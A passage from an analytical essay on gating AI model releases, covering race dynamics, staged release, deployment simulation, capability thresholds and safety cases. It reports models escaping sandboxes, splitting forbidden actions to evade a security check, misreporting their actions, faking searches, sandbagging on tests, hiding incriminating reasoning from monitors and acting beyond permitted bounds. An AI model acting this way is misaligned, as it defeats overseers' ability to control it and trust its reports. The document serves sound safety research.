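| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk in every row is higher when developers know each other's capabilities, because some races turn out to be close and the leader then gives up most of its safety. This makes staged releases a worry, since each stage shows rivals how far a developer has got.

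The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and there are no regulators or customers who might punish a careless team. It also leaves out the main benefit OpenAI claims for early release, which is that developers learn how to make the next system safer. If teams learned from deployment how to reach the same level of safety with less delay, they would choose more safety. The model still shows why a developer can sincerely prefer caution and yet cut its own precautions when a rival is close.

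It also shows that lowering enmity might help, since at e = 0 nobody has a reason to cut safety. OpenAI's charter has a clause about helping other organizations with safety, instead of racing them, in the late stages of developing AGI. A team that intended to do this would behave as if its enmity were low. By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

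Such a clause protects a careful developer from losing to a careless one for no benefit. But if several developers adopt it, one careless release can loosen everyone's standards, and each developer can correctly say that it adds little to the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would need to be willing to slow down when protections were insufficient, and did not make this conditional on its rivals' actions.

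### Does staged release speed up the race?

A release can attract competitors by showing that something is possible and that people will pay for it, but it also brings in money for the next system. GPT-2 provides some evidence of both competition and restraint. Within six months, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. But Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases of their own, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the models already public.

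As other groups built similar models, they adopted similar caution, at least for a few months. By November 2019, others had released larger language models than GPT-2, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give the field a full example of one. Developers that now compete for billions of dollars in sales have much stronger reasons not to follow a cautious rival's example than the groups involved in 2019, which were giving their models away.

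### When the first step is already too large

In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, rejects the idea that uncertainty is a reason to learn by deploying. MIRI argues that if superintelligent AI has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. OpenAI argues that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so developers have to test systems in the real world.

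The two positions differ most over what happens when a test goes badly. As in the support desk's trial of D, small steps limit harm only if the harm is roughly proportional to the size of the step and the operator can stop in time. A system that could copy itself out of the company's control would meet neither condition, no matter how few users it had. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for failures such as bad advice or fraud, because people survive them and can learn from them.

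The attack on Hugging Face also happened before any release, while OpenAI was testing its models internally, so limits on customer access could not have prevented it. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until about a week later. It now treats internal development as a separate route to harm that needs its own safeguards. The first deployment step that matters may therefore be the first time a developer runs a new model with tools and a network connection.

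Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody decided to make. Each version of GPT-2 added a little to the one before, and each new tier of users for a hacking model may look much like the last. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing each proposal with an early, well-studied version as well as the latest one. The FDA's rule on unreviewed updates partly does this. The comparison works only if the reviewer has the authority to refuse a change that looks harmless next to the latest version.

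### Would withholding lead to larger jumps?

Defenders of iterative deployment reply that withholding a system can be dangerous too. If AI systems improve by 10 points a year on some scale of ability, yearly releases expose the public to jumps of 10 points. If developers instead wait three years and release only their latest system, the public faces a jump of 30 points, with no experience of the systems in between. Governments would have had less reason to prepare, and only the developers would have had access in the meantime.

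The argument assumes that a developer that delays release keeps developing at the same pace. If it also stops training new models, its systems do not improve during the delay and the jump does not grow. The jump might still come later, because chips and methods would improve during the pause and the developer could use all the improvements at once when it resumed. This later jump would be smaller if much of the progress comes from running and studying large models, which a pause would prevent.

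Releasing systems can also make the jumps larger. If income from yearly releases raised the rate of improvement from 10 points a year to 15, the public would still have one year to adapt to each jump, but each would be 15 points. Withholding a system for one year at the slower rate would produce a jump of 10 points.

In 2026, OpenAI combined the two kinds of delay, postponing Astra's release and holding back several training runs for later versions. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, six days before Astra reached its first customers, so work on the next system resumed before there was any evidence from customers' use of Astra.

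## Gating systems that can do what no earlier system did

When a new AI model can complete tasks that every earlier model failed, the operator's log has no examples of those tasks being completed and no record of the damage a system that capable might do while completing them. A deployment gate based on the log therefore has the least evidence about the model's new abilities, which are the ones that most need testing.

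### What a jump in ability does to the log

For a language model, a situation is the conversation so far, and an action is the text or command it produces next. Suppose a new model writes a correct 200-word proof that the old model could not have found in practice. If the old model was half as likely as the new one to choose each word, the proof has an importance weight of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Overlap technically holds, because language models usually give every word some probability, but no log could realistically be long enough to contain the proof. Many operators also block the least likely words, so the old model's probability of writing the proof may be exactly zero.

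A better estimator cannot fill this gap. Suppose two new models have the same hacking skills. One uses them only when a customer asks for a security test, and the other also uses them to get past obstacles in ordinary work. A log recorded before either model existed would be the same whichever model was being evaluated, so no method could use it to tell them apart.

More capable models also take on longer tasks, and the weights multiply with every decision, as in the support desk example. If the old model usually gave up after 20 steps, the log has almost no data on what happens at step 100.

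Customers' requests change too. People who used to ask for help with a single function may ask for a whole program once a model can write one. Importance weights don't correct for these new requests, because they only account for the new model choosing different actions in situations the old model also faced.

Even the list of possible actions can change. An operator who gives a model a payment tool knows about the new action. But if the model finds a gap in the software that confines it, it gains actions the operator never listed, and nobody can calculate their probabilities.

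### How large recent jumps have been

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same harness.

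With a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. Many news reports exaggerated the jump by comparing that figure with Sol's 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model scored three times as high after a change of settings. An operator can therefore cause a jump in ability without training anything, and would miss it if the gate ran only when the model changed.

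OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another jump, this one in what Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, suggest that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra in that mode, but it monitors its models partly by reading their reasoning, and it has less to read when a model needs to write less of it.

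Neither result shows that Astra behaves differently with customers. ARC-AGI-3's games, unlike most work, are deterministic and have fixed goals. A model may also have an ability that it rarely uses.

### Evidence of new behavior

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that a model designed to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI was using internally, failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when their software environment blocked them, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it found a way out after an hour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened its safeguards and then restored limited access.

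Smaller updates can bring little new misbehavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They knew of only one significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations over that time, which was that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. An audit of conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. A few releases from one company are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a predecessor's record is a fair guide to how a small update will behave and a poor guide after a large jump in capability.

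### Rejecting by default

The simplest response to missing evidence is to keep the old system. This stays within the gate's allowed error rate without requiring any data, and the old system should perform as it has before if conditions stay the same, but the operator loses any benefit the new system would have added.

Conditions may change, though. A model that defends a computer network could do worse every month as attackers get better tools, and last year's log would not show it. Refusing to release a model also leaves the risks of developing it internally. Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal a company's research advances and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model.

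OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of rejection, because the company had evidence against the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more inclined to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

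This was a comparison with the baseline, and OpenAI didn't need a log to make it because it could run the new model on tests. The tests already measured deception and unauthorized actions, so OpenAI could see if the new model did worse on either. A harmful new behavior that no test measured would not have counted against the model. OpenAI may also lose little by rejecting the model, since it hoped to train later models from the same base. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

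### Accepting a model on an assumption

To accept a new model without new data from customers, an operator needs an assumption that connects the model to existing records. One such assumption is that people will ask the new model for much the same things as the old one. Williams and colleagues used it to build a method called deployment simulation. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer in place of the old model's. Another model then grades the new answer for misbehavior.

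A formula shows what this changes. The average outcome after release is the sum, over all situations x and actions a, of

p(x) × π(a | x) × r(x, a),

where p(x) is how often the situation occurs, π(a | x) is the new model's probability of taking the action, and r(x, a) is the average result. Methods differ in where they get each part.

| Method | Situations | New model's actions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
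| Importance weighting | Log | Log, reweighted | Log |
| Deployment simulation | Log | New model | Automatic grader, simulated tools |
| Purpose-built test | Test designer | New model | Grader, test environment |
| Limited release | Selected users | New model | Actual use |

In a simulation, the new model produces its own answers, so it does not matter that the old model would never have given them. But the operator has to trust the simulated requests and the grader.

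When the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult past conversations. But for GPT-5.4, whose rates were often close to its predecessor's, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was for the calculator trick. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

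Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for updates of ordinary size, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

New requests show why. Suppose a simulation finds serious misbehavior in 0.063% of familiar tasks, and 1% of the tasks that customers bring to the new model are of a kind the log does not contain. The log puts no limit on the rate in those tasks, so the overall rate could be as high as

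0.99 × 0.063% + 1% = 1.06%,

or about 17 times the simulated figure. This is the same worst-case interval as for an untried action, with an unfamiliar request in its place.

The 0.063% figure comes from OpenAI's simulation of Astra on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra had 34 serious violations and Sol had 73 on the same tasks. If the two counts are independent, Astra's rate is at most 66% of Sol's, using a one-sided 95% bound. An ordinary gate would easily pass Astra on this measure.

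That bound accounts only for sampling error. A monitor identified the violations by evaluating the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have violated at the same rate. A gap that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest are recognizable without the reasoning, but it is more plausible for subtle ones.

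The possibility of a test also came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out tasks where it came up for either model made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer violations. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, whose requests differ from the public's.

If the assumption holds, the operator keeps all of the new model's abilities and still learns how often it misbehaves on familiar requests. As in a small rollout, though, very rare harms would probably not appear.

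### Permitting only familiar actions

An operator could instead restrict the new model to actions its predecessor took often, much as SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for any action with too few records. The log then contains evidence about each permitted action in the situations where the old model took it. The new model loses most of its new abilities under this restriction, but it may choose better among the familiar actions.

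A model can combine permitted actions in ways that the log does not contain. Suppose a support agent is allowed to look up an account, change its email address and send a password reset. The log contains thousands of harmless uses of each action. But an agent that does all three in a row for a stranger gives that person control of someone else's account.

Choosing one of 50 permitted actions at each of ten steps gives about 10¹⁷ possible sequences. A log of 10 million tasks contains at most one in ten billion of them. Most sequences are useless, but a more capable model is better at finding those that achieve something, including ones that get around a rule.

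Data on single steps would be enough if each step's risk depended only on what the desk had recorded. Here the risk of a password reset depends on who asked for the new email address. If the desk does not record this, the final step will look normal, and a rule about single steps cannot stop it.

OpenAI found this problem in its long-running model, which got around a security check by splitting a forbidden action into parts that looked harmless. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work, then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. Since the test cases came from failures the company already knew about, they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch sequences nobody has seen.

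Restrictions also fail if the model can remove them. Even if a barrier held every earlier model, those models may all have given up quickly. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This tests the barrier against the abilities it has to withstand if the testing models are as capable as the contained model and try as hard.

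### Buying coverage with limited access

A limited release produces records of the new system at work, which the other responses do not. OpenAI's process goes from research to use by its own staff and then to use by customers, with a safety review before each move. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists access control among five practices that developers currently use against the worst kinds of misuse.

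The records are evidence of how the model behaves for the people who had access, during the time they had it. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model 20 tasks a day for ten days, and none of the 200,000 tasks ends in disaster. The 95% upper bound on the rate of disasters is 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000. If the company then opens the model to the public and receives 10 million tasks a day, that bound allows up to 150 disasters a day, even if the public uses the model exactly as employees did.

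To get this coverage, the operator must accept a delay and whatever harm the trial causes. The method fails if one early failure is irreversible or if the harm comes from people outside the trial. Restricted access does not solve the coverage problem, because it produces good data on one group and the operator must still assume that everyone else resembles that group.

### Capability thresholds

For their most advanced models, AI developers combine these responses with rules that depend on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" in a dangerous field, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't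 plan to release the model. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical in September.

The rule can call for caution when evidence is missing. In August, OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said it "cannot rule out" that level, expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

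A threshold doesn't require old logs because the developer measures ability by running the new model. The measurement can still be too low. Two settings cut Sol's measured score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than half, and when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without being detected. Crossing a threshold also establishes only that safeguards are necessary. How well developers can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough depends on how closely its tests resemble real attacks and real use.

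OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level of ability. Ability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss a large gain in ability that came from better reasoning.

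### Tests before release

In OpenAI's simulation of very hard hacking tasks, described earlier, Astra never attacked systems outside its assignment. AISI ran a similar simulation in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI's instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. Someone with only OpenAI's result could have computed a low upper bound on the rate that was valid for OpenAI's test but far too low for AISI's.

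It is unclear which test is closer to real use. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could get hurt, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

Apollo Research, an independent group, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a remark that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

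Models can usually recognize purpose-built tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every set of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Deployment simulation therefore solves much of this problem for chats. However, it regenerates only the next response and cannot show how the user would have reacted, so it can miss problems that emerge gradually. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

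Like thresholds, these tests work for actions that no earlier model took, but someone has to anticipate the situations in which those actions would matter.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for a new model might cite simulations, tests and the results of a limited release, and explain why they apply to the planned use. It adds no data, but it is useful because the developer has to state the link between test and deployment as a claim that a reviewer can challenge.

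On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes aviation's standard of rigor hard to reach. Its guidelines include limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitors that can pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only training, so they would not by themselves justify a release.

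Many safety arguments rely on several layers of protection. Suppose containment, monitoring and the model's own restraint each fail in 5% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one situation in 8,000. But if in 1% of situations the model has a new ability that defeats all three, they fail together in at least one in 100. No one can tell from the records of earlier models which figure is closer, since none of those models had the ability.

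Westover objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He also compares waiting for a model to fail its review to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may work more slowly than expected. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute agrees that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but it proposes to work out better practices with the companies.

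If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a model, a strict reviewer should refuse it, just as the 2015 procedure returns "no solution found" when the data are too weak. Westover doubts that reviewers would do this. Approving a safety case is a matter of judgment, without the numerical threshold of a statistical gate, and he expects that under heavy pressure to continue, companies would go on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval.
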